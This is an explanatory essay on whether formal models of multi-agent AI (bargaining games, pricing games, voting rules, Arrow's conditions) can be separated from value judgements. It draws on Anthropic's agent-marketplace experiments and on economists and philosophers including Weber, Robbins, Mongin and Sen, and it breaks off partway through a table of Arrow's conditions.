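# Formal modelling and value judgement in the governance of multi-agent AI systems

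## What are formal models and value judgements, and where do they meet in AI governance?

A formal model is a simplified mathematical description of a situation, exact enough that conclusions follow from it by proof or calculation. Most models of group decisions come from game theory and social choice theory. Game theory covers situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Social choice theory covers procedures that turn many individual opinions into one collective decision, such as elections. Economists and mathematicians developed both theories with people, firms and states in mind. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and to the human institutions that decide how to train and regulate those agents.

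People who use formal models often describe a division of labour in which the modeller works out what would happen and someone else (a minister, a company board, the public) decides whether it would be good. On this view, the modeller makes only descriptive claims, which are claims about what is, was or would be the case, including what follows from stated assumptions. The other party makes value judgements, which are sincere assertions that something is good, fair or just, or that someone ought to do something. A modeller who writes "suppose that equal shares are fair" to see what follows has not made a value judgement, because the supposition is not a sincere assertion. Value neutrality is the position that modellers can and should do their professional work without making value judgements. Philosophers and economists have long debated this position, and AI agents have added new cases to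 the debate.

### Agents that decide together, and the people who govern them

AI agents have already bargained over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees told its language model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging platform. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards handed over the goods. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was.

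These agents negotiated, but agents can also vote on a shared plan or trade under a common rule that fixes the price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) forecasts that dealings between agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well. This is a guess by a company that sells agents. But even a small market, such as one for used bikes, needs rules, whether or not the forecast is right.

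Human institutions govern such agents in several ways. A company chooses a training procedure, a regulator writes binding rules, and an advisory panel reports on what the regulator might do. Training involves a collective decision because the usual methods for shaping a language model's conduct rely at some point on human feedback. As Conitzer (2024) pointed out in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, somebody must therefore choose which humans give that feedback and how to combine their answers when they disagree.

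Rules for negotiation are a newer case. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while honouring a fair outcome, so that it can work out "negotiating norms" for its agents. The open questions include how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how it should judge the other agent's reliability without growing ever more suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment. The governing body in this case is a private company, and Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* points out that the firms that design the agents write the rules until there is a law.

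How hard should an agent bargain, then? A small model helps to show which parts of that question mathematics can reach.

### A game between two bargaining agents

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how well an outcome serves a player's aims.

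Another used-bike sale, with invented figures, shows how this works. The seller would accept any price above $40 and the buyer would pay up to $80, so a sale creates a gain of $40 for them to divide. Each sends an agent, which can either be candid about its owner's limit or bluff. If both agents are candid, they settle on $60. If only one bluffs, the price moves $12 in its owner's favour. If both bluff, half of all sales fall through and the rest close at $60, so each owner gains $10 on average. The table lists the seller's gain first.

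| | Buyer's agent is candid | Buyer's agent bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent is candid | $20, $20 | $8, $32 |
| Seller's agent bluffs | $32, $8 | $10, $10 |

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. The seller's agent does better by bluffing whether the buyer's agent is candid ($32 rather than $20) or bluffs ($10 rather than $8). The same is true for the buyer's agent, so mutual bluffing is the only equilibrium, even though both owners would do better if both agents were candid. This structure is called the Prisoner's Dilemma.

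Conitzer gave a more worrying example, in which two agents each pick a number and each has goals that agree almost exactly with humanity's. The only equilibrium is terrible for both the agents and people. He added that any standard learning algorithm based only on an agent's own payoff would lead to this equilibrium if both agents used it. So two agents can each have good goals and still produce a bad result together.

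An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one participant better off without making another worse off. Mutual bluffing is not Pareto-optimal, because both owners do better under mutual candour. The other three outcomes in the table are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one owner gets $32 and the other $8, so the criterion doesn't help in choosing among them.

To rank the outcomes further, an analyst needs a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for a group. Adding up the gains gives $40 for mutual candour, $40 for a one-sided bluff and $20 for mutual bluffing. Scoring each outcome by the smaller of the two gains gives $20, $8 and $10. A one-sided bluff therefore ranks above mutual bluffing by the sum and below it by the minimum. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the payoffs do not determine which formula to use.

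Programmers already write such formulas into the systems through which agents trade. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the IT company Cognizant's account of its own demonstration, describes a coded intermediary that sets the price between a buyer's agent and a seller's. In one example, a traveller will pay up to $1,000 for a package and the provider will accept as little as $910. The intermediary sets the price that maximises the buyer's gain multiplied by the seller's. That price is $955, at which each side gains $45. At $930, the buyer would gain $70 and the seller $20, for a product of 1,400 instead of 2,025. The gains add up to $90 at either price, so maximising their sum would not determine which price to use.

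### Preferences, votes and axioms

Every payoff represents a preference, which is an individual's ranking of options. A modeller may take the ranking as the person states it, infer it from the person's choices, or assume it. A guessed ranking can differ widely from a stated one. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, the participants ranked ten books, and each one's agent formed its own ranking after a five-minute chat. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, while a random ordering would agree on about half. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but an analysis that took the agents' rankings as the participants' preferences would get the order wrong for 39% of pairs.

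An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many individual rankings, votes or scores into one collective result. Suppose three agents act for three flatmates who are deciding whether to switch electricity contracts, and two of the flatmates prefer to switch. The same preferences lead to a switch under majority rule, but to keeping the old contract under a rule that requires everyone to agree to a change.

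An axiom is a precisely stated property that such a rule may be required to satisfy. Anonymity is a simple one: if any two voters exchange ballots, the result must stay the same. Both rules for the flatmates satisfy it. A rule that lets the leaseholder decide alone does not. That a given rule satisfies a given axiom is a descriptive claim, and a proof can establish it. Whether the flatmates should insist on anonymity is another sort of question, since the leaseholder may think that signing the lease ought to count for something. (Attractive axioms can also turn out to be incompatible with one another, which makes insisting on them costlier than it looks.)

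### Describing, judging and advising from the same table

Used descriptively, the bike game yields a forecast that both agents will bluff. The forecast can be wrong, because it assumes that the numbers capture what the agents pursue and that the agents pursue it competently. Evidence from Project Deal suggests caution. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on what aggressive buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. Bargaining hard is not the same as bluffing, and 69 volunteers from one office are a small sample. Even so, a modeller describing that market would need evidence for the $12 advantage in the table, which the experiment does not provide.

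Ruthless agents did have a slight advantage in the book market. According to Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher on a measure that used Claude's ranking of the books, while having the stronger model raised the score by 0.12.

When the bike game is used normatively, it supports a claim about what the agents ought to do, such as that they ought to be candid. The payoff table alone can't justify that claim, but adding the premise that agents ought to bring about a result that is better for both owners, where one is available, would be enough. Someone who thinks deceit is wrong in itself could reach the same conclusion without looking at the payoffs.

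The prescriptive use is advice to someone with a given aim. An owner who wants the most money for the bike should send an agent that bluffs. (Some game theorists would say that a rational agent "ought" to bluff. That "ought" takes the player's aim as fixed, so it is also advice.) Now suppose the marketplace's operator can detect bluffs and wants neither side to bluff. The operator should charge $13 for each bluff. Bluffing against a candid partner would then bring $19, less than the $20 from candour, and bluffing against a bluffing partner would lose $3, while candour would gain $8. A charge of $5 would be too small, because bluffing would still be the best reply to a candid agent. Candour would be the best reply to a bluffing agent, so there would be equilibria in which only one side bluffs. But an operator who cared only about completed sales might be content with $5, provided the agents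 settled into one of those equilibria, because sales collapse only when both sides bluff.

All of this advice has the form "to get this, do that". Each piece is a descriptive claim about means and ends, true or false whatever anyone thinks of the end, and the adviser need not share the client's aim. But the choice of client still makes a large difference. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. It separates work that takes an individual's viewpoint from work that takes the viewpoint of a social planner, an imagined official who chooses for the whole group. One of its examples is whether a navigation app could steer a population of drivers to a traffic pattern that is better for some than uncoordinated driving and worse for none, while keeping it in each driver's interest to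 take part. An engineer with a single paying driver would use the same model of the roads to answer a different question.

### From "is" to "ought"

The step from the payoffs to "they ought to be candid" is an example of a problem David Hume raised in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality move from "is" statements to "ought" statements without explaining how one could follow from the other. Later philosophers drew the principle that no "ought" follows from factual premises alone. In the bike game, the argument would be that mutual bluffing leaves each owner with $10 on average and mutual candour leaves each with $20, so the agents ought to be candid. Both premises are true of the game, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, such as that agents ought to choose whatever leaves both owners better off. Logicians have to set aside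 some trivial exceptions to the principle. For example, "the bike sold for $65" entails "either the bike sold for $65 or the seller ought to refund the money", but this doesn't establish that the seller has a duty to refund anything.

Real data leave the same gap. Clubic reports that in the book market, the agents with more cooperative instructions accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Even if that figure were exact and held everywhere, Anthropic could not decide from it alone which instructions its agents should have, because someone has to judge how much a slightly worse book for one user matters compared with no book for another.

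Hume's point does not support either of two stronger claims often made alongside it. The first is that value judgements are beyond argument, like a taste for coffee. People can argue against a value judgement by showing that it clashes with another the same person holds, or that it has consequences the person would not accept. They can also dispute the factual claims behind it. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), called a value judgement basic if its holder would keep it whatever the facts turned out to be, and nonbasic otherwise. Someone who thinks hard bargaining is unfair only because it takes money from the other side holds a nonbasic judgement, and the result for aggressive buyers in Project Deal gives that person some reason to reconsider it.

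Philosophers disagree about the other claim, that people can always state the facts without making value judgements. Ordinary descriptions of agents often use words such as "cooperate", "exploit" and "fair", which both describe behaviour and praise or criticise it. Dafoe and colleagues preferred the name "Cooperative AI" to labels like "multi-agent AI" because it conveys a social goal.

In a subtler case, Anthropic writes of Project Deal that people with the stronger model got "objectively better outcomes". That is true financially, since for the same item the stronger model took in $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. But 28 participants had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, and when they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The prices and the rankings are both facts, but treating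 the prices as the outcome is a value judgement about what counts as doing well. Someone who wants to keep the description free of that judgement could report the prices and drop "better". It is harder to say whether the same fix would work for a whole formal model, in which somebody has chosen the players, the options and the payoffs.

### Separable in what sense?

People who ask whether modelling and value judgement are separable may mean different things. The two are separable in logic if every value judgement in an argument can be stated as a premise separate from the factual ones, as in the argument about the bike. They are separable in practice if modellers working with real data, clients and deadlines can finish a job without making value judgements. Separability in logic does not guarantee separability in practice, because a modeller may have to pick a welfare function, or decide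 whose payoffs to include, before there is any argument to set out. Separating the two in practice is probably harder for some games than for others. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) contrasts games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one notion of cooperation stands out, with bargaining problems, where several efficient norms compete.

Trying to separate formal modelling from value judgement might be worthwhile even if nobody fully succeeds. That depends on whether the attempt makes the remaining judgements easier for outsiders to find and contest, or mostly hides them behind the label "descriptive". A person can consistently hold that modelling and value judgement are logically separable, that no working modeller ever quite separates them, and that modellers should try anyway.

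## Can modellers avoid value judgements?

Economists have long argued about whether they can avoid value judgements, because governments ask them for advice. In 1890 John Neville Keynes divided economics into a positive science, a normative science and an art. He used the example of the interest rate, which the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin repeats in *Normes et jugements de valeur en économie normative* (1999). The positive science is the study of what determines the actual rate, the normative science is the study of what rate would be fair, and the art is the search for ways to bring that rate about. Later economists disagreed mostly about the normative branch. Some thought it had no place in professional work, and others doubted that anyone could separate it from the positive branch.

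In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), Mongin describes three positions in this quarrel and defends a fourth.

### Four positions on neutrality

Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) is the best-known statement of strong neutrality, the position that economists should never make value judgements in their professional work. Robbins wrote that economics "deals with ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations", and that there is a "logical gulf" between them. He therefore wanted to move welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people, out of economics and into ethics. By 1942, the view was common enough for Wilhelm Röpke to complain, in *A Value Judgment on Value Judgments*, that a great number of social scientists thought it beyond dispute that any judgement about what ought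 to be in economic life was scientifically illegitimate.

But a gulf between two kinds of statement doesn't show that the same professional shouldn't make both. Robbins also relied on Hume's principle about "is" and "ought", but Mongin points out that "this is a good policy" contains no "ought". An economist who says it has evaluated the policy without saying that anyone ought to adopt it. Not every evaluation is ethical, either. Economists often praise choices as rational, so keeping ethics out of economics would not keep value judgements out. Mongin (2018) concludes that Robbins's arguments are essentially unrelated to the very strong conclusion he drew from them.

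Robbins took the language of values from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose demand was milder. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber asked scholars to keep the facts they establish strictly separate from their own evaluation of those facts. He thought that professors should not preach to students who cannot answer back, but he admitted that this was an evaluation of his own, which science could not prove. Those who did preach had at least to make clear which statements were which. He also attacked two ways of seeming neutral. One is to "let the facts speak for themselves" after choosing them to favour a conclusion. The other is to seek a middle way between opposing evaluations, which is no more scientific than either extreme. (By the same reasoning, a modeller who averages two welfare functions in order to look impartial has simply adopted a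 third.)

Weak neutrality allows economists some value judgements but tries to contain them. Abram Bergson, Paul Samuelson and Ian Little held this view in the 1930s, 1940s and 1950s. They assumed that the value judgements economists need are few, easy to find and separable from everything else they say, which Mongin calls the containment claim. Their list consisted of a judgement that Pareto-superior outcomes are better, a position on whether and how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and a broad commitment to equality. Their method was to define a term first and evaluate afterwards. In the bike game from the previous section, for example, the economist can show by arithmetic that mutual candour leaves both owners with more money than mutual bluffing. Calling that outcome better is a value judgement, which the method requires the economist to state separately.

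Pattanaik (2019) argues that a value judgement needs to be stated even when everybody agrees with it, though doing so can feel pedantic. People in one society may be healthier and better educated than people in another. To conclude that the first society is better in any respect, we must also assume that it is good for people to be healthy and educated, which is a value judgement even if nobody would deny it.

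Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist, defended strong non-neutrality. He wrote in 1958 that a disinterested social science has never existed and, "for logical reasons, cannot exist". He thought that social scientists' concepts express what they care about, so they should declare their values. Mongin replies that an economist can study income inequality in France without thinking the French distribution good or bad. The economist presumably thinks inequality is worth studying, but that judgement need not affect the measurements. Many terms in economics are also plainly factual, such as tons of cement or numbers of supermarkets, and so is the number of messages that two AI agents exchange before they strike a deal.

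Mongin's position, weak non-neutrality, lies between Myrdal's and that of Bergson and his colleagues. He accepts that much of economics is purely factual, but he thinks economists rightly make many value judgements, some of which are hard to spot and some of which are inseparable from the factual claims they accompany. Strong neutrality and strong non-neutrality are both too sweeping to defend for long, so the remaining dispute is over the containment claim.

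### A test in two stages

Mongin uses two stages to decide whether someone has made a value judgement. He first checks whether the statement uses an evaluative predicate. A predicate is the part of a statement that says something about its subject, such as "is just" or "weighs two tons". He then checks whether the speaker sincerely asserts the statement. The speaker has made a value judgement only if both conditions are met.

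The second stage exists because people say things they do not assert. An actor playing Hamlet who tells Horatio that there are more things in heaven and earth makes the same statement as Hamlet, but the actor is reciting and makes no judgement. Economists sometimes do something similar when they repeat the assumptions of their field.

Two statements about equality illustrate the first stage. "The more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" uses the clearly evaluative predicate "just". "In most countries, income is less unequally distributed than wealth, as measured by the Gini coefficient" is factual. An economist can calculate the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), without having an opinion about what it should be.

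"People with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty" is harder to classify. Poverty is an observable condition and also a bad one to be in. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Mongin calls a predicate thick if it both describes and evaluates. He imagines an economist who says that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care do not live in poverty. A critic answers that they do, if they can afford nothing more. The two may agree about everything such people own and eat. According to Mongin, they draw the line in different places because they disagree about how bad that life is, and they will not settle the matter until they discuss that question. An economist who sincerely applies the word "poverty" therefore makes a factual judgement and a value judgement in the same statement.

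"Competitive markets are efficient" is a theorem under the textbook definitions of "competitive" and "efficient", and the test does not apply to what follows from definitions alone. Some economists argue that their whole theory of welfare is neutral for this reason. If "efficient" is used more loosely, the sentence may be a factual claim about markets or praise for them, and a reader often cannot tell which from the sentence itself.

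Context matters at the second stage too. A writer who says "Some economists believe that raising the interest rate is a good policy" is reporting other people's opinion. If the writer adds that these economists have overlooked a bad consequence, the writer seems to have taken a side. But suppose the writer is Alan Greenspan, when he was head of the US central bank, trying to influence the currency markets. He may say that the consequence would be bad without believing it. Mongin concludes that in that case he has made an evaluative statement but not a value judgement.

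Mongin thinks that "prefers" is an evaluative predicate, since to prefer Burgundy to Bordeaux is to believe that Burgundy is preferable. Someone who says "I prefer Burgundy" therefore makes a value judgement, but someone who reports that Dan prefers Bordeaux does not, because the belief is Dan's. So a modeller can fill a payoff table with other people's values without making a value judgement, provided those people really hold them.

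### Cooperation, collusion, exploitation and social welfare

Mongin devised his test for economics. The extension below to the vocabulary of research on AI agents is original to this report, so any mistakes in it are not his.

Suppose two shops sell the same bike helmet, which costs each shop $40. Ten customers each want one and would pay up to $80. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Each shop has an AI agent that sets its price at either $60 or $70. The table lists the first shop's profit first.

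| | Second agent charges $60 | Second agent charges $70 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent charges $60 | $100, $100 | $200, $0 |
| First agent charges $70 | $0, $200 | $150, $150 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the bike game. Each shop earns more if its agent charges $60, whatever the other agent does, but both shops earn more if both agents charge $70 than if both charge $60. Game theorists usually use the label "cooperate" for the strategy that is better for both players when both choose it. By that convention, two agents that hold the price at $70 are cooperating, though their customers, who each pay $10 extra, would probably call this collusion.

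"Both agents charged $70" is factual. "Both agents cooperated" is also factual if "cooperate" is only the name of a strategy. But a researcher who says that the agents "learned to cooperate" usually means that something went well, which makes the term thick (both descriptive and evaluative). "Colluded" suggests that something went badly. It also has a legal sense, in which the agents' owners broke competition law, and a lawyer who thinks that law is foolish could sincerely use the word in this sense without condemning anyone. The legal sense is hard to apply, though, because lawyers disagree about whether two programs that never communicate can have agreed on anything.

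"Exploitation" also has a technical sense. Game theorists often call a strategy exploitable if a well-chosen reply to it earns the opponent more than equilibrium play would. In the bike game, an agent that is always candid is exploitable, because a bluffer makes $32 against it and only $10 when both agents bluff. Saying so does not blame the bluffer, whereas writing that "the agent exploits trusting customers" does blame the agent. A paper can shift from the technical sense to the moral one within a page.

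"Social welfare" is the most misleading of these terms because it sounds like a measurement. Raising the price of the helmet from $60 to $70 increases the shops' combined profit from $200 to $300. It also reduces the customers' combined gain, compared with the $80 each was willing to pay, from $200 to $100. Social welfare therefore rises if it means the sum of the payoffs in the table, stays at $400 if the sum also includes the customers' gains, and falls from $20 to $10 if it means the smallest gain that anyone makes.

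All three results are correct, and each counts as factual when the modeller names the formula. But the formula alone can't establish that "the higher price does no harm to social welfare" if the speaker means that society is no worse off. Calling a formula "social welfare" doesn't answer the motivating question of social choice theory, which Sen (1999) describes as how people with diverse preferences and concerns can arrive at cogent judgements about "social welfare" or "the public interest".

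### An agent that reports which option is fairest

The test is harder to apply when the speaker is a program. Suppose the three flatmates from the previous section ask a software agent to compare two electricity contracts. The first would save two of them $30 a month each and save the third flatmate nothing. The second would save each of them $15 a month. The agent displays "The second contract is the fairest", and the flatmates sign that contract.

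"Fairest" is an evaluative predicate, so the statement passes the first stage, but it is unclear who sincerely asserts it. If a programmer has defined the fairest option as the one with the largest minimum saving, the program compares $15 with $0 and displays a sentence. It is in much the same position as the actor. The programmer may have copied the formula from a specification without believing in it, and does not know about these flatmates. The company that sells the agent may advertise its recommendations as fair, but it has no opinion about this contract.

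So it is possible that nobody judged the second contract to be the fairest, even though the flatmates acted on that judgement and gave up $15 a month in combined savings as a result. This limits the test's usefulness for governance. It identifies people who make value judgements, but an auditor would also want to find where somebody's choice of formula takes the place of a value judgement. A modeller who says "I made no value judgement" may be telling the truth and still have left the user to accept one.

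An agent built on a language model raises a further difficulty, because there may be no line of code that defines "fairest". Its answer comes from training and might change if a flatmate rephrased the question. People dispute whether such a model can sincerely assert anything, but the flatmates don't have to settle that. They can ask the agent to list what each person would save under each contract, and then argue about fairness themselves.

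Bargaining agents are closer to Greenspan. If a seller has told an agent to get as much money as possible and the agent writes "$65 is a fair price", the sentence is a bargaining move, not evidence that $65 is fair or that anyone thinks so.

### Studying a value without sharing it

Modellers who claim to be neutral usually defend themselves with a distinction Weber made famous, between judging that something is good and studying someone else's judgement that it is. Economists turned this into a rule that a statement is normative if the economist making it is making a value judgement, and positive if the value judgement is someone else's. Mongin thinks this rule fails.

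Mongin's main objection concerns Weber's example of a scholar who studies a typical trade unionist. The scholar wants a coherent and reasonably complete account of what such a person values. Real trade unionists contradict themselves and leave many questions unanswered, so the scholar has to drop some of their opinions and add others. Logic rules out keeping two contradictory opinions but doesn't determine which one to drop. Mongin suspects that scholars tend to keep the values they themselves hold.

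The claim about logic is right. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. If a person has ranked only their top three, 5,040 complete rankings are still consistent with that answer, and someone has to choose among them or leave the ranking incomplete.

The suspicion about scholars is weaker. Weber had already written that a scholar may construct a typical attitude that conflicts with the scholar's own norms, and historians do this whenever they describe a worldview they detest. Mongin's best evidence is a single case. In a 1951 book, the economist Kenneth Arrow attributed to Bergson's theory a condition that Bergson had never adopted. Mongin says the only explanation is that Arrow himself found the condition compelling. But Arrow may have misread Bergson, or needed the condition for his proof.

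The objection also matters less when the people in the model can be asked what they prefer. In Anthropic's book market, the company could check each agent's guess at a ranking against the participant's own, so a wrong guess was an ordinary factual mistake. Models of AI governance often include "the public", "a cautious regulator" or "humanity", whose preferences nobody can check in this way. The modeller has a great deal of freedom in choosing those preferences, and Mongin's suspicion is reasonable in those cases.

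In Mongin's second example, an economist writes that Muslims in East London think it despicable to eat pork, and that this affects how much pork people there consume. The economist adds, as a warning to the reader, "I myself disapprove of eating pork." Under the rule, the sentence about pork consumption then becomes normative, which is absurd and shows that the rule is bad at classifying work. The example is only a weak objection to Weber, though, because an economist who openly marks a personal opinion is doing what Weber asked. Hammersley (2017) defends Weber more broadly, arguing that people reject his view of neutrality mostly because they misunderstand it.

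Modellers also defend their neutrality by saying that they take the client's aims as given and advise only on the means. For Weber, "do this to get that" just restated the claim that this causes that. Mongin answers that economists rarely work this way. In the 1960s Milton Friedman proposed that the money supply should grow by a fixed percentage every year. His followers gave central banks some advice on how to achieve this, but they spent most of their effort defending the target, which meant weighing the lasting harm of inflation against a temporary gain in jobs. Advice about means also holds the end fixed, so it can't be used to judge whether reaching one end with few resources is preferable to reaching another with many.

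Still, the means-and-ends defence works when the end is precise. In the bike game, a marketplace operator who wanted neither side to bluff needed to charge $13 for each bluff, and a modeller who calculates this remains neutral. But clients are seldom that precise. Weber himself noticed that people who agree on a general purpose usually turn out to mean different things by it once they discuss how to achieve it. If an operator asks for a market that "works well", a charge of $13 would suit them if they meant honesty, but $5 might if they meant completed sales. The modeller can ask which they meant, but one who picks a meaning without asking has made the client's value judgement for them.

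### Replacing the loaded word

The best reply to Mongin is that a modeller who meets a thick predicate can stop using it. The economist in the argument about poverty can write "has an income below $5 a day", and the researcher with the two shops can write "both agents charged more than the equilibrium price". Both statements are factual, and readers can add their own evaluation. Mongin would object that nobody can extract the descriptive part of "poverty" without distorting the word's meaning. But the economist has openly replaced the word with a technical term, and so makes no claim about what "poverty" means.

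Weber recommended this kind of care with words, though he knew it annoyed people, because "nothing is too 'pedantic' if it is useful for the avoidance of confusions". He reluctantly accepted the word "progress" where it meant better means to a precisely given end, but he wanted to drop "adaptation" altogether. He considered whether the Mormon settlers around Salt Lake were better adapted than the few Native Americans who had lived there before them. One person may admire the settlers' numbers and achievements, and another may prefer the earlier way of life. Weber thought that no science could resolve this disagreement and that the word "adapted" merely hid it.

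Some of Robbins's followers at the London School of Economics tried to make welfare economics factual by replacing its central idea, "X is better for everyone than Y", with "whenever people can choose between X and Y, they all choose X". Mongin objects that hardly anyone would be interested in the results if that were all they meant. That may be so, but a finding can be interesting because of people's values and still be factual. Patients care about survival rates after surgery because they want to live, but a statistician can compile those rates without asserting that life is good.

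Choosing a replacement is more of a problem. The helmet agents colluded if "collusion" means charging more than the equilibrium price, but not if it means exchanging messages about prices and they exchanged none. A researcher who has to pick one definition will probably think about which conduct is worth catching. Researchers can easily avoid the choice in a paper by reporting the result under both definitions, but a regulator writing a rule can't. The definition then determines which shops pay a fine, and a modeller who recommends one because it catches the right shops has made a value judgement.

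Readers also tend to read the ordinary meaning of a word into its technical use. A name like "Cooperative AI" implies a social goal however the paper defines it. A modeller who wants to be neutral has to use a label like "strategy C" throughout the paper instead.

Replacement can therefore make almost any single finding neutral, which is a real success against Mongin's claim that facts and values are sometimes inseparable. It does less for the containment claim. The modeller has to notice every loaded word first, and many look innocent, like "better" in Anthropic's phrase "objectively better outcomes". Once modellers start looking, the value judgements turn out to be neither few nor easy to find. A research project of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Economics: Value Neutral or Value Entangled*, takes a similar line. It advises economists to recognise the distinction between facts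 and values but to reject the dichotomy, because some debates that seem to be about facts concern values just as much. (There is also an argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, that even purely factual findings involve value judgements.)

### Arguing about value judgements

Many economists wanted neutrality because they thought argument could not settle disagreements about values. Robbins wrote that when people disagree about values "there is no room for argument". Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, says this view once dominated economics, and credits Amartya Sen with making a powerful case against it over many years.

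Part of that case is Sen's distinction between basic value judgements, which their holders would keep whatever the facts, and nonbasic ones. He discussed these types in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967) and returned to the distinction in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Suppose someone says that a rise in national income makes a country better off. Sen would ask whether they would say the same if the poor had become much poorer. If they would not, the judgement is nonbasic, and statistics about the incomes of the poor are relevant to it.

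A single circumstance in which the person would revise a judgement is enough to show that it is nonbasic. Showing that it is basic would require testing every conceivable circumstance, which is impossible. Sen concluded that some value judgements are demonstrably nonbasic but that none is demonstrably basic. So nobody in an argument about values can show that further facts would not change a person's judgement.

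Would someone who thinks an AI agent should never bluff still think so if both owners had agreed beforehand to allow bluffing, as poker players do? Would they think so if a bluff were the only way to expose a fraudulent seller? Many people would hesitate over one of these cases, and the discussion can then turn to how often such cases arise.

Some people would not hesitate, such as Weber's convinced syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist committed to actions like the general strike. A social scientist can show him that these actions will not improve the workers' position and may provoke a reaction that harms it. If he is consistent, this will not change his mind, because he acts to stay true to his convictions rather than to succeed. Sen's distinction offers no way to persuade him. It adds only that the failure of one argument does not prove that every other argument would fail.

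Facts alone don't overturn even a nonbasic judgement. The person who changed their mind about national income did so because they also cared about the poor. Someone who didn't care about the poor could accept the same statistics and keep the original judgement. Sen's distinction is therefore compatible with Hume's principle, since the new conclusion rests on both a fact and another value the person already held.

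This leaves more room for argument than Robbins's remark suggests, and part of his own book supports this. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he says that many pressing difficulties arise because people have failed to coordinate their aims, not because they disagree about ultimate ends. The same people want low prices as consumers and security as producers. Weber, too, thought that discussion could show people what their values imply, what they would have to give up to act on them, and which of their other values would suffer. A modeller can do much of this work without taking a side. If an official says that shops should never match each other's prices at $70, the modeller can ask whether the official would still think so if a price war drove one shop out of business and the other then charged $80. If the official is unsure, the modeller can try to find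 out how likely that outcome is.

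## Are the theorems of social choice neutral?

If any part of the study of group decisions is free of value judgements, it ought to be the mathematics. A theorem about voting rules doesn't depend on anyone's selection of data or guess about a client's aims. Social choice theory consists largely of such theorems, so people who think modellers can be neutral have good reason to point to it.

### Nine ballots and three winners

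Suppose nine households share a boiler. Each has an AI agent that votes on its behalf on whether to keep the building at 18°C (A), 20°C (B) or 22°C (C). Four agents rank the options A>B>C, three rank them C>B>A and two B>C>A. The winner depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | How it works | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first choices only | A 4, B 2, C 3 | A |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes its ballots to their next choice | B goes out, then C beats A by 5 to 4 | C |
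| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third | A 8, B 11, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | Compares the options two at a time | B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 | B |

All four counts are correct, but they don't settle which winner is right. A has the most first choices, but five of the nine agents rank it last. A majority prefers B to either alternative, but B has the fewest first choices. Anyone who cites one of these facts in favour of a winner is assuming that it is the fact that should count.

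Some further facts would help. If the households had agreed beforehand to use instant runoff, C would be the valid winner, though they might still have agreed to a bad rule. If the agents were estimating something, such as which temperature would cause the least damp, a surveyor could measure the damp and find out which policy was right. One could then test which rule finds the right answer most often. But these agents are reporting what their households want, so there is no separate right answer for a rule to find. (The ballots may also depend on the rule. Under plurality, the two agents that rank B first could get C instead of A by voting for C.)

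### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a voting rule might have to satisfy on every possible set of ballots, not just in one vote, and asked which rules satisfy them all. He published his answer in 1951 and revised the list in 1963. *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics* (Mongin, 2006) gives the five conditions that have since become standard.

In the statements below, x Rᵢ y means that agent i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means that agent i ranks x strictly higher. A rule takes the rankings R₁, …, Rₙ of all n agents and returns a result R for the group, where P means "strictly higher" in that result. The wording closely follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*.

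| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Social Ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Unrestricted Domain | The rule can handle any combination of rankings | R exists for every list R₁, …, Rₙ |
| Weak Pareto | If every agent ranks x above y, so does the group | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
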